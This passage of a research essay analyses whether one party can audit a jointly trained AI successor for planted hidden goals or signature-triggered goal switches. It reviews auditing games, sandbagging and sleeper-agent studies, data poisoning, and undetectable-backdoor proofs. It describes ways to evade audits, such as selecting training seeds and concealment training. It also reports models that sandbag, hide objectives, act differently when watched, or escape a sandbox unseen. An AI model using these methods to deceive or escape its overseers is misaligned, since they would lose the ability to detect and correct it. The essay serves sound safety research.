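tests. With ε at 1% and r at 99%, the number rises from 300 to 30,000. If the successor recognises every test, no number is enough.

The successor can also make the opposite mistake and take a real opportunity for a test. In the running example, cheating on the 60-unit decision leaves A with 80 if the situation is real. If it is a test, B discovers the sabotage, the merger collapses, and A is left with the 40 it can expect from war. Behaving honestly gives A 50 either way. If p is the successor's estimate of the chance that it is being tested, cheating pays only if

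80(1 − p) + 40p > 50,

which means p has to be below 75%. B could therefore deter this successor, even without catching it, by staging four convincing versions of the moment for every real one. That would put p at 80%. The difficulty is making the staged versions so good that the successor cannot tell them apart from the real one, and a more capable successor would presumably be better at spotting flaws.

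### Recognising a small tilt

B may see the successor cheat without recognizing it. In a close case between A and B, an honest successor could decide either way, so B can detect a bias only by counting how often each side wins such cases.

Suppose an honest successor decides comparable close cases for A half the time, and a sabotaged one does so 51% of the time. B watches n cases. If the successor is honest, A wins 0.5n of them on average, with a standard deviation of √(n × 0.5 × 0.5), or 0.5√n. If B accepts a 5% chance of accusing an honest A, B should raise the alarm when A's wins are more than 1.645 standard deviations above 0.5n.

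B also wants a 95% chance of catching real sabotage. For that, the alarm level must lie 1.645 standard deviations below 0.51n, the number of wins the sabotaged successor would produce. The standard deviation is almost the same in both cases, so the gap between the two averages has to satisfy

0.01n = 2 × 1.645 × 0.5√n.

This gives √n ≈ 164.5 and n ≈ 27,000.

For other small tilts, the number of cases B needs is about 2.7 divided by the square of the tilt. A tilt a tenth as large takes a hundred times as many cases, so B would need 2.7 million to tell 50.1% from 50%, but only about 265 to tell 60% from 50%. If all the cases were worth the same, A would have to choose between a small gain that is hard to detect and a large one that is easy to detect.

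A successor that moves the split from 50% to 51% has changed one decision in a hundred. If B could recognise each changed decision, about 300 tests would be enough. B has no answer key showing which decisions changed, so it needs about ninety times as many tests.

B might get around this with *matched controls*, pairs of test cases that differ only in whose interests are at stake. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a thorough test for secret loyalties would need them. B could present each dispute twice, swapping A's and B's positions the second time. B doesn't need to know which decision is right, only that the same argument should win both times. In the example, the sabotaged successor changes 2% of the decisions that should go to B, and each pair contains one such decision, so about 150 pairs, or 300 tests, would probably expose it.

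This works perfectly only if the honest successor treats both cases in each pair identically and the exchange leaves the dispute otherwise unchanged. A dispute over wire may have an exact mirror image if A wants paperclips and B wants staples, but many disputes will not if A wants wilderness and B wants computing power. Real models are also somewhat inconsistent. If an honest successor failed to match on 5% of pairs, B would again have to count mismatches instead of relying on a single one.

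B could also compare the successor with a second model. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* suggests having models from several companies work on the same problem and check each other's answers, because one principal is unlikely to have corrupted them all. B could train its own version of the successor from the agreed recipe and look for decisions where the two differ. But separate training runs would probably disagree on some close cases even if both models were honest, which opens another route to sabotage.

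A could run the agreed training twice, honestly, with different random seeds. The two models would probably differ slightly in how well they treated A. A could then hand over the more favourable one and delete the other. A would have planted nothing, and honest training could have produced the same successor.

We can show how little B could learn from the finished model by ranking all possible honest results on a scale u from 0 to 1, according to how much they favour A. We set the scale so that a single honest run is equally likely to land anywhere on it. The better of two runs falls below u only if both do, which has probability u². The better run therefore has a probability density of 2u, compared with 1 for a single run.

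B's best rule is to accuse A whenever the result is likelier under sabotage than under honesty. That happens when 2u is greater than 1, or when the result favours A more than the typical run does. The better of two runs lands in this upper half 75% of the time, so B catches the sabotage in 75% of cases. A single run lands in the lower half 50% of the time, so B clears an honest A in 50%. If sabotage and honesty are equally likely beforehand, B is right in

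(75% + 50%)/2 = 62.5%

of cases. No further inspection of the model can improve on this, because a model chosen in this way is otherwise just like any other honest model with the same value of u. B would do worse in practice, since B would need many training runs of its own to learn what the typical result is.

A's gain is small too. If honest results follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 unit, keeping the better of two runs gains A about 0.56 units on average. Keeping the best of ten gains about 1.5 units, but B's best guess about whether A had done this would be right about 85% of the time.

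B can do much better by controlling the training process. If both rivals watch a single run, A cannot discard a result. A might still rehearse the run in private and then propose the random numbers that gave it the best result. The rivals can prevent this by generating the random numbers jointly, with each committing to its part before seeing the other's. Joint generation also guards against hidden backdoors.

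### Signs inside the model

B can also look inside the successor, but some of the usual methods for finding backdoors would fail to find a hidden goal. Kwon gives the example of Neural Cleanse, which checks classifiers for backdoors. For each label, it searches for the smallest change to inputs that makes the classifier assign them that label. An unusually small change suggests that someone has built in a shortcut, and it shows roughly what the trigger is. A hidden goal may create no such shortcut, because no particular feature of the input always leads to the same bad output.

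Kwon argues that a hidden goal should have other signs instead. For example, the model must represent its principal as distinct from other actors and give that principal's interests a special status, which researchers could look for in the model's internal activity. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* suggests training a *probe*, a small classifier that reads this activity, to recognise "authority" or "deference", and then checking whether descriptions of a suspected principal set it off.

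*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* warns that even in an ordinary model, it may be hard to tell loyalty to someone from knowledge about them. A shared successor is supposed to care about A, so B would need to measure how much it cares. B can compare that measurement with the same one for B, since an honest successor should care about both equally. But nobody has shown that a probe can measure the weight a model gives to a goal precisely enough for this comparison.

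Kwon identifies another advantage for testers, which is that the list of plausible principals is short, while the possible triggers for a backdoor are practically endless. However, each loyalty check takes more work, because the tester has to compare the model's behaviour across many situations and rule out chance, whereas a suspected trigger can be confirmed by running the model once and looking at the output.

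*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) estimates how many conversations a systematic search would take. A tester would pair every plausible principal with every condition that might activate the loyalty, and run perhaps 20 automated test conversations for each pair. With 25 principals and 100 conditions, that makes 50,000 conversations. B has only A to investigate, so it would need 2,000 for the same 100 conditions. Listing the conditions is harder, because the list has no natural end and a hidden goal might affect behavior only under a condition that B never thought of.

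A can also prepare the model for obvious tests. A tester might claim to be the principal and ask for something forbidden, or have the model complete a sentence that begins "my secret loyalty is to" and check which names get high probability. The post on schemer motivations that lists these tests adds that a competent attacker would have trained the model to pass them.

Deliberation is the sign most directly relevant to a waiting goal, because a model looking for its chance has to consider whether each situation offers one, even if it then does nothing. Kwon suggests looking for this deliberation in the model's written reasoning, its internal activity, and the probabilities it gives to actions it does not take. A successor that decided a dispute fairly but came unusually close to favouring A might reveal a hidden goal. If this worked, B could detect the goal without waiting for the rare decision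 on which the successor cheats.

A shared successor should think about A's interests all the time, so B would learn little from finding such thoughts. Reasoning about whether B is watching, or whether some act is too risky, would be much more suspicious, but the successor might do very little of it. A could try to plant a goal that the successor deliberates about only when large resources are at stake, so that the deliberation is almost as rare as the act. Kwon calls these methods "somewhat aspirational" and notes that researchers looking for accidental misalignment face the same unsolved problem. With a goal switch, the deliberation might appear only after the trigger.

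B can study what these signs look like instead of guessing. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* points out that defenders could copy the attacker's method by planting loyalties in their own models, then study what distinguishes those models. The paper presents this as a possibility, not a likely outcome. B would be well placed to try it because it knows the agreed training recipe and has the finished weights.

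An attacker who knows which tests are coming can also keep adjusting the model until it passes them. It therefore helps B to keep some tests secret and run them after A can no longer change the model. Both rivals could do this if they froze the successor's weights before either began its final inspection.

### How much training data a hidden goal needs

Kwon expects that planting a goal takes more corrupted training data than planting a simple backdoor. B would then have more chances to notice the corruption, at least if the rivals keep a complete record of the data.

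Simple backdoors need very little poisoned data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights from scratch. To teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, they added documents containing ordinary text, then the phrase, then random gibberish. The attack failed with 100 of these documents, but 250 were enough at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

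Lamerton and Roger compared a simple backdoor with a more complicated loyalty in the same kind of model. For the backdoor, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer one odd sentence by declaring love for a certain politician. After fewer than 900 training examples, it did so every time. For the loyalty, they trained models to encourage users towards extreme acts, such as political violence, but only if the user already held extreme views and the act would benefit that politician. This took about 60,000 conversations, and the models still showed the loyalty in only about 70% of new conversations that should have activated it.

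The ratio of roughly 67 to 1 supports Kwon's expectation, but it does not measure how much training a persistent hidden goal would need. The loyalty was still narrow, and part of the data taught the models when not to act. When Lamerton and Roger left out those examples, the 7-billion-weight model also showed the behaviour in 22% of conversations without the right condition and in 19% of those about a different politician. A goal that is always active has no special condition to learn, so it might need fewer such examples, but it would have to guide many more kinds of decision.

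They also tested whether another model could spot the corrupted data. They mixed it with ordinary conversations, drew 100 at random from each mixture, and had the second model rate how concerning each conversation was from 1 to 5. When 12.5% of the mixture was corrupted, 5 of the 7 conversations with the highest rating were corrupted. When 3.125% was corrupted, 1 of the 3 with the highest rating was. One correctly flagged conversation could be enough to start an investigation. But samples of 100 would contain on average about 12 and 3 corrupted conversations, respectively, so the second model probably gave most of them a lower rating. The corrupted conversations also encouraged violence, which is much easier to spot than slightly unfair decisions about resources.

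Kwon thinks data for planting a dangerous loyalty may also look more suspicious, since it has to identify the principal and might have to teach the model when to act and when to hide. Kwon gives this less weight than the amount of data, partly because of Phantom Transfer, the attack that passed on a fondness for the United Kingdom through text that never overtly mentioned the country. The attack still worked when defenders told a model exactly how it operated and had that model filter the data, and also when they had a separate model paraphrase every example. But favouring a country is very different from planning on its behalf, and Kwon considers it an open question whether such methods can transmit a whole goal.

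An attacker might avoid the problem of data by altering the written principles that developers use to shape a model's behaviour. These principles are supposed to have broad effects, so a small change to them could affect much of what the model does. In a merger, the equivalent would be the text of the compromise goals, which B would presumably read very carefully.

The reader who proposed the bluebell code phrase doubted that much data would be needed, because a capable model already knows what most organisations want. It has also seen many examples of people who push a hidden agenda while trying to seem neutral, such as advertisers, propagandists and disloyal employees. The reader therefore predicted that a fairly small amount of training could link that pattern to almost any well-known principal. Kwon conceded the point about knowledge but replied that knowing how to serve someone differs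 from being disposed to do it, so training would still have to make the model pursue the goal in situations unlike its examples. Neither had an experiment that settled how much data this takes.

The reader's argument is stronger for a shared successor, although this is again an inference. The agreed training has to teach the successor what A wants and make it pursue that. A would only need to shift the balance between two goals the successor already has, rather than introduce a new principal or motive.

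Even so, A could not easily teach a small tilt through examples that lean slightly A's way. If A's examples decided close cases for A 51% of the time, the successor, like B, would need roughly 27,000 of them to detect the tilt reliably, and with that many B could find it by counting. A would need examples that carry the tilt in a form B does not know how to count, as the text in Phantom Transfer did.

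## What audits of deliberately altered models have found

Since 2025, researchers have run *auditing games*, which are close to B's task. One group secretly alters a language model, and another tries to find out what changed. Each model came from a single developer and none was built to balance the goals of two rivals, so applying the results to a shared successor is an inference.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

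In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a version of the company's model, Claude, the secret aim of getting high scores from its *reward model*, a program that rates answers during training, even when this made the answers worse for people. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, the researchers taught Claude about 52 fictional reward-model biases, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate, whatever the dish.

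Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the work on Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights that anyone can download. They first trained it on synthetic documents describing invented biases in reward models, then trained it to favour answers that exploited those biases. Finally, they trained it to resist questions meant to make it reveal its secret aim. This last step fitted the aim of getting high scores, because one of the invented biases was that reward models give extremely low scores to answers admitting that flaws in training affect a model's behaviour.

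To test whether the model had a goal or only a collection of habits, the researchers left five biases out of the second stage of training. The model exploited those too, although it had only read about them. It had apparently learned to seek whatever reward models rate highly, so it is a fair example of a persistent hidden goal.

In the original game, four teams investigated Claude without knowing its hidden objective. Three had the model's weights and a sample of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages through an API, the interface that paying customers use, and failed despite extensive efforts.

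The researchers had trained Claude to keep its secret when it spoke as the assistant, but some of the evidence came from having it write the user's next message instead. Marks told VentureBeat that the simulated user would sometimes "totally spill the beans". This method needs no access to the weights, but a careful saboteur could block it. In the original work, it revealed information about the biases in 1.2% of samples, and a related method, having the model continue a text about an assistant that behaves strangely, did so in 11.4%. Sheshadri and colleagues found that both methods almost never worked on their own model after its concealment training.

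Other evidence came from inside the model. A *sparse autoencoder* is a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many *features*, which tend to respond to recognisable subjects. In the replication, one feature became active when the model recommended films for no reason, wrote needless decimal places or urged people to vote. The same feature also responded to the synthetic documents about reward models. An auditor who noticed this would have a clue that these seemingly unrelated quirks had a common cause. However, the clue was weakened because the feature also responded to chemistry and other technical subjects, and nobody tested whether it would have led an audit team to the answer.

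The game cannot show whether the weights or the data mattered more, because the three successful teams had both. Anthropic's later *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* offers some evidence. It describes an AI agent that played the same game by itself and won 13% of the time. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the figure rose to 42%, largely because a single agent tended to fixate on its first idea. Tools that examine the model's internal activity and a search engine that finds training documents by meaning were both key to winning. The researchers had also used this game while developing the agent, so the 42% may overstate its ability.

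The search engine could find the biases because the synthetic documents described them in plain prose. In a merger, B should have the complete training data, which is more than any of the four teams had. But A would know that B would read the data, and would have good reason to avoid documents that describe the sabotage. If A could plant its goal through harmless-looking text, as in Phantom Transfer, a search by meaning might find nothing.

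### Fifty-six altered models

Testing auditing methods on one hidden objective gives little evidence of how well they work. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 altered versions of Llama 3.3 70B, covering 14 behaviours. Some behaviours are obvious, such as constant flattery, and others are subtle, such as a slight preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. That preference is close to the fixed bias a rival might plant in a shared successor.

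Each behaviour comes in four versions. The researchers instilled it through either documents describing it or sample conversations showing it. They then taught the model to hide it, either by having it imitate discreet answers or by a stronger method that also penalised confessions.

The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model. It investigated every altered model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses named the behaviour. It had no access to the training data.

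| What the agent could use in addition to chat | Access | Share of audits won |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, written in bulk by a helper model | Black-box | 58.0% |
| User messages written by the altered model, collected in bulk | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Forced openings for the model's answers, written in bulk | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated tester | Black-box | 30.9% |
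| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

The three best methods all use a second model to produce many varied inputs. Without the second model, the same methods did no better than plain chat, partly because the agent underused them. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it.

White-box tools helped in some cases. One altered model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 with an *activation oracle*, a model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. Two of the black-box methods did slightly better, with 15.

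White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models taught from documents and given the weaker concealment training. They made almost no difference on models taught from conversations, and they lowered the rate by 3 to 4 percentage points on models with the stronger concealment training. A tool can harm an audit by giving the auditor false leads. For example, models steered towards honesty often reported faults they did not have.

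These results seem to conflict with Marks and colleagues' game, where the only team without white-box access lost. The two projects hid different things, and many of the AuditBench behaviours are visible in ordinary conversation, but the missing training data may also explain part of the difference. Full access to the weights may be much less useful to B without a record of everything the successor learned from.

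The way a model was altered affected audit results as much as the choice of tools did. Across all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of its audits of the easiest type of model, which was trained on documents and had the weaker concealment. It succeeded in 22.2% of its audits of the hardest type, which was trained on conversations and had the stronger concealment. On that type, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A rival could use these results from *AuditBench* to choose the type that is hardest to audit.

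We can work out what such a rate would be worth to B. Suppose B begins with a 50% suspicion that A has sabotaged the successor, and that B's audit never accuses an honest one. If the audit catches 22% of sabotage, a clean result lowers the suspicion to

(0.5 × 0.78) / (0.5 × 0.78 + 0.5) ≈ 44%.

In the running example, an honest successor gives B 50, one that secretly serves only A gives B nothing, and war gives B an expected 40. B should therefore merge only if it puts the chance of sabotage below 20%. If B starts at 50%, it needs an audit that catches more than 75% of sabotage. None of the tools in the table came close to that rate on average, although B could use a far better auditor than Claude Haiku 4.5 and could spend much longer on the audit.

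The calculation is generous because it leaves out false accusations. Every model in AuditBench had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark cannot measure how often an auditor would accuse a model without one. In a merger, a false accusation would also be dangerous, since it could start a war.

### Alterations that depend on the situation

Backdoors in language models became a prominent safety concern in January 2024, when Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. When they trained the models against prompts that provoked the bad behaviour, some models learned to recognise their trigger more exactly, which hid the backdoor better.

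A few months later, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, also at Anthropic, reported that simple probes could detect these sleeper agents. They recorded the model's internal activity as it answered "yes" and "no" to a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous, then used the difference between the two recordings to score other prompts. Building the probe required no examples of the bad behaviour. Given one prompt with the trigger and one without, it ranked the triggered one as more suspicious over 99% of the time. The researchers cautioned that the way they had planted the backdoors might have made them unusually easy to detect.

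The more serious limitation for B is that this probe relies on activity recorded while the model processes a trigger. Before the hand-over, B has no triggers to show the successor, so the probe has nothing to detect.

Later audits of several kinds of conditional behaviour have had very different results. One of the 14 behaviours in *AuditBench* was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and to treat everyone else normally. The auditing agent rarely found it through chat alone or with any white-box tool. But when a helper collected user messages written by the model, many of the imaginary users claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The model had learned from text about such users, so it reproduced them when asked to imitate a user. A trigger that A taught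 through examples might leak in the same way, but a trigger based on a digital signature would not, because the model does not contain the key needed to produce the signature.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's procedure for checking new models. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work inside Anthropic, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, and to behave normally elsewhere. Two other versions were benign. An automated tester produced about 2,100 conversations, and a human researcher then had two hours to judge all five models. The researcher classified all five correctly, with more than 97% confidence that each saboteur was one.

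The automated tester alone would have flagged only one of the three. It marked most of the incriminating conversations correctly, but lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of transcripts, many of which contained other minor misbehaviour. The human found the evidence by reading the worst-scoring conversations. B could make the same mistake if it relied on averages, since a loyal successor and a disloyal one may differ in only a handful of conversations.

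These saboteurs were easy to detect because nobody had trained them to hide, and they sometimes wrote down their intentions. One received an improper order to deploy an AI model outside the company. It refused, after writing in its reasoning that the order might be a test and that refusing could build trust and give it more freedom for sabotage later. A model waiting for a chance to pursue a hidden goal would behave the same way, and an observer who saw only the refusal would have seen no sign of sabotage. The auditors could also guess the condition that triggered the sabotage in advance, because work inside Anthropic is an obvious place for a disloyal Claude to do damage.

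The auditors did much worse against an opponent who was trying to fool them. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied models that hide what they can do, which is called *sandbagging*. One team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, prepared five models. Two performed below their real ability on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were benign, but some had odd habits meant to attract suspicion, such as overusing double negatives.

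*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* reports that an auditing team spent 160 hours working with transcripts, prompts and probes, and classified one of five models correctly. The team accused all three benign models of sandbagging and missed one of the two sandbaggers. It gave that model a 25% chance of being a sandbagger and called it "the only model that should be deployed". The model had learned to copy a weaker model's answers, including the mistakes, so its poor results looked genuine. Probes correctly flagged one sandbagger across many tests, but the benign models' odd habits also triggered them, and the team did not know which readings to trust.

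In a second phase, the auditors could train the models. Training on a single correct worked example was enough to restore a sandbagger's full ability, which exposed the sandbagger they had missed. But the same training sometimes improved benign models too, and the team still classified only two of the five correctly. The study is too small to yield a reliable detection rate, since it had one auditing team and ten altered models, including those from a practice round.

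A triggered backdoor in a shared successor would probably be harder to find than sandbagging. A sandbagger misbehaves in every relevant test unless it is given its password, so the auditors could see the low scores and only had to decide whether they reflected the model's true ability. A goal switch would give B no such symptom. B also couldn't use the treatment that worked in the second phase, because it requires a correct answer to the kind of input on which the model misbehaves, and B would have no such input.

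Lamerton and Roger found that black-box audits did poorly on narrow loyalties that a model acts on only under certain conditions, and *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports the same.

Other researchers have since tested whether such a loyalty can be broadened by *constitutional training*, in which a second model judges a model's answers against a written set of principles. They started with a 1.5-billion-weight model that already had such a loyalty and measured how evenly its disloyal answers were spread over five types of action. After training, the evenness score rose from 0.54 to 0.81 and the model used one type of action that the original never had, but it did not become less selective about when to act.

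Auditors who did not know the principal never detected the loyalty, before or after this training. Those who knew the principal detected it 10% of the time before and 19% after. B is in a similar position to the auditors who knew, because it has one obvious suspect. The increase fits the expectation that a broader loyalty gives an auditor more to notice, but the evidence comes from one very small model with one principal, and an AI judge did nearly all the scoring.

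### Models that suspect a test

The argument that B can find a hidden goal by sampling depends on the successor being unable to tell a test from real use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's most capable models, considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

That number has to be compared with how often the model suspects a test in real use. The danger to an audit comes from a difference between the two rates, because a model that suspected a test equally often in real use could not rely on that suspicion to choose a safe time to misbehave. The AISI study also found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether they are monitored, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on its results.

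Auditors can respond by making tests more convincing. In a project from Anthropic's fellows programme, researchers gave an automated auditor the system prompts, tools and code from real deployments, so that it no longer had to invent them. The tests' average "realism win rate" rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate at which models cheated on their tasks did not change significantly. B would have less to copy from, because no successor in charge of both sides' resources has been deployed.

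Tests also depend on what an auditor can read, and models are becoming able to do more without writing anything down. 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra, a model from OpenAI, solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The limit for the earlier models in the comparison was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a particular subject out of their written reasoning when told to, though they still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. A saboteur hoping to deceive B would want the successor to have both abilities, because B might otherwise find the hidden goal by reading the successor's reasoning, as the auditors of the overt saboteurs did.

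In another of AISI's experiments, models tried to break out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what they can do, while a monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Although the researchers had switched off the model's safeguards, it declined to try in 64% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that required the most complicated actions.

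Such results have led some researchers to rely more on looking inside the model. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has turned towards monitors that read a model's internal activity, partly because monitoring outputs and written reasoning may become less effective. The team has struggled to explain fully how a model works, but is making progress on translating its internal activity into text. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, although the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. B would need more reliable monitors than Anthropic does, because a developer can combine a fallible monitor with other safeguards and correct the model later, whereas B gives up its resources and shuts down.

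### Always-active and triggered alterations

Auditors have had most success with alterations that show up in ordinary use. In the game run by Marks and colleagues, the model added chocolate whenever a recipe came up, and auditors could easily find flattery in *AuditBench* by chatting with the models. Finding conditional behaviour depended on guessing the condition or getting the model to reveal it. No team in these games had to find a cryptographically protected trigger, and the theorems on undetectable backdoors suggest that testing outputs would not have helped them find one.

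*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* points out that a loyalty activated by a password is as hard to find as an ordinary backdoor until someone uses the password, but afterwards involves the same goal-directed thinking as a loyalty that is always active. A monitor could then detect any signs of that thinking. In a merger, B would already have handed over its resources by then, and would have to rely on monitors that kept working without B's involvement.

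The saboteur also needs to know whether the sabotage worked. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that this could help defenders, because they might also find whatever method an attacker uses to confirm a loyalty. The argument is much stronger for a persistent hidden goal than for a backdoor. To check a hidden goal, A would have to watch how the successor treats each side, and B could run the same tests. To check a backdoor, A only has to use the trigger, which B doesn't know. Experimenters who plant a trigger can therefore always be certain whether it works, but B could not be.

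All of these audits may make the task look easier than it would be in a real merger. In most of them, researchers added one behaviour to a finished model with brief extra training. Sheshadri and colleagues note that such training changes a small and readable part of a model's internal activity, and that a behaviour that emerged more diffusely might be harder to find. No team in an auditing game has yet had to find a slight bias toward one of two goals that a model is supposed to have.

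The auditors and the models were also fairly evenly matched. Human researchers and small AI agents audited models no more capable than the people who had altered them. A superhuman successor might understand B's tests better than B does, and *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* concedes that a superintelligent schemer could get past any monitoring. B might be superhuman too, with auditing tools far beyond those of 2026. The experiments can't be used to estimate which advantage would be greater, because nobody has measured how detection rates change when auditor and model both become more capable.

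## Whether a rare trigger can redirect a successor's goals

The backdoors in the cryptographic theorems change one answer at a time. To take over a shared successor, A would need a *goal switch*, a trigger that changes what the successor tries to achieve from then on. Nobody has published a goal switch for a system that balances two rivals' goals. Much of the case that one is possible is inferred from theorems about classifiers and from experiments in which a cue changes a language model's behaviour across many subjects.

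### Three payloads

A backdoor's *payload* is what the model does when it receives the trigger. The narrowest payload is one fixed output. For example, A might plant a backdoor that makes the successor approve a payment of 1 unit to A each time it receives the trigger. To gain 10 units, A would need ten triggers and ten payments waiting for approval.

*Obedience* is broader because, after the trigger, the successor carries out whatever instructions come next, even if they violate the compromise goals. A does not have to foresee the situation, but someone must be there later to give the orders. In Dai's plan both rivals shut down after the merger, so A would have to leave written orders or an ally behind.

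A goal switch needs no orders, because the successor works out for itself how to serve A.

| Payload | What A chooses when planting | What must arrive later |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed output | The exact output | A trigger for every use |
| Obedience | Only the trigger | A trigger and instructions |
| Goal switch | The new goal | One trigger |

Tom Davidson of Forethought distinguishes loyalties that need no password, which are persistent hidden goals, from loyalties that a password activates. The second kind is a goal switch, since the password makes the model start pursuing the hidden goal. Davidson also lists a password that removes all of a model's safeguards and makes it obey any instructions. He finds this attack much less worrying than the two loyalties, but thinks it may be much harder to defend against.

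The three payloads can overlap in a system that acts on text. If an obedient successor receives the order "from now on, serve only A", the result is a goal switch. Even a fixed output could cause a goal switch if it stated the new goal and the successor then acted on it. A payload's effect therefore depends on the successor as well as on what A planted.

### The goal switch as a policy

Let h be the successor's history, meaning everything it has read and done so far. Let V(h) be 1 if any input in that history carries a valid signature from A, and 0 otherwise. Write π_C for the policy that pursues the compromise goals and π_A for the policy that pursues A's goals alone. The sabotaged policy is

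π(h) = π_C(h) if V(h) = 0,

π(h) = π_A(h) if V(h) = 1.

The trigger stays in the history, so once it appears, V never returns to 0 and the backdoor stays active. Goldwasser and colleagues, by contrast, studied classifiers that process each input separately, so their backdoor affects only the input that carries the signature.

Their proof of black-box undetectability still applies. Suppose B has an efficient test that tells π from π_C using as many rounds of conversation with the successor as B likes.

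1. Until B sends a valid signature, the two policies respond identically, so B learns nothing about which one it faces.
2. The test can therefore succeed only if it sends a valid signature at some point, and its advantage is at most the probability that it does.
3. Anyone could run the same test against the honest policy, check each message with the public verification key, and keep the first valid signature.
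4. That person would have forged A's signature, which the security of the signature scheme rules out except with negligible probability.

This argument holds whatever π_A does, so the payload can be a single payment or a complete change of goals. It requires both policies to run in polynomial time. It also assumes that B sees only the successor's responses and not their timing, since a signature check that noticeably slowed them down could reveal the backdoor. By the same reasoning, the successor will not stumble on a trigger in its own thoughts while working unless it can break the signature scheme.

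Non-replicability matters less here than it did for the bank. Someone who steals a loan classifier's trigger learns an input that gets a loan approved, but a stolen trigger for a goal switch can only make the successor serve A, so B would only want to use it as proof of sabotage. A trigger that makes the successor obey accompanying instructions is riskier for A. If the signature covered only a password, B could copy the signed password and add its own instructions, so A would have to sign the instructions too.

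### Why the white-box proofs stop short

B will have the successor's weights as well as its answers. The sabotaged policy contains a verification key, a signature check and a link from that check to the successor's goals, and no one has proved that A could hide all three in an ordinary trained network.

Proving that a backdoor in a deep network is undetectable is difficult partly because the weights of an honestly trained network follow no known formula. Eggen and colleagues describe finding one as an open problem. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the 2022 white-box proofs had a known random distribution to compare the sabotaged weights with. In a deep network, a hidden signal also has to survive passing through many layers.

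In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) proved a white-box result for some deep networks. The first layer must be a random matrix that stays fixed during training and compresses n input numbers into m numbers, with m smaller than n. The later layers can learn, but they must not stretch or shrink differences between inputs too much. The saboteur picks the first layer so that adding one secret vector to any input leaves the output almost unchanged.

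Even a tester with unlimited computing power has an advantage of at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, in telling the sabotaged network from an honest one. Here n is the number of values entering the layer and m is the number it compresses them into. If the layer compresses a million numbers into 100, the advantage is at most about 1%. Unlimited computing power helps so little because honest networks of this kind also contain pairs of inputs that produce nearly the same output. Finding such a pair is computationally infeasible, but in the sabotaged network A knows how to make one.

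With this payload, A can alter an input in one fixed way and the network will treat it as unchanged, but the network does not gain a new goal or remember the input afterwards. Bogdanov and colleagues also report a weakness in the 2022 backdoor for random Fourier features. By their measure, someone without the key can efficiently outperform its owner, so the key gives A no special power.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) proves the broadest white-box theorem. It covers any training method, provided the developer scrambles the finished network with a strong form of program obfuscation. The backdoor is then undetectable and non-replicable. But honest models have to go through the same scrambling, or the scrambling itself would look suspicious. The paper also extends the approach to language models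 with *steganography*, which hides messages in ordinary-looking text.

Kalavasis and colleagues doubt that white-box undetectable backdoors exist for every training method. A simple example supports this view. If the rivals choose the random numbers together and make the computation exactly repeatable, honest training can produce only one set of weights. B can repeat the run and check that every weight matches. A could then plant a backdoor only through the agreed training data.

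### How much machinery a general model needs

A classifier that approves loans has no goals, so a saboteur who wanted to give it one would have to build in a great deal. A shared successor already knows what A wants and how to bring it about, because serving A is part of its job. If its goals take the form of a weighted sum, the goal switch only has to change the weight:

w(h) = 0.5 + 0.5·V(h).

The trigger raises the weight on A's goals from 0.5 to 1 and leaves the successor's planning, knowledge of the world and description of U_A unchanged. An honest successor needs all three too, so B could not treat any of them as evidence of sabotage. A neural network probably wouldn't store this weight as a single number, but the change could still be small.

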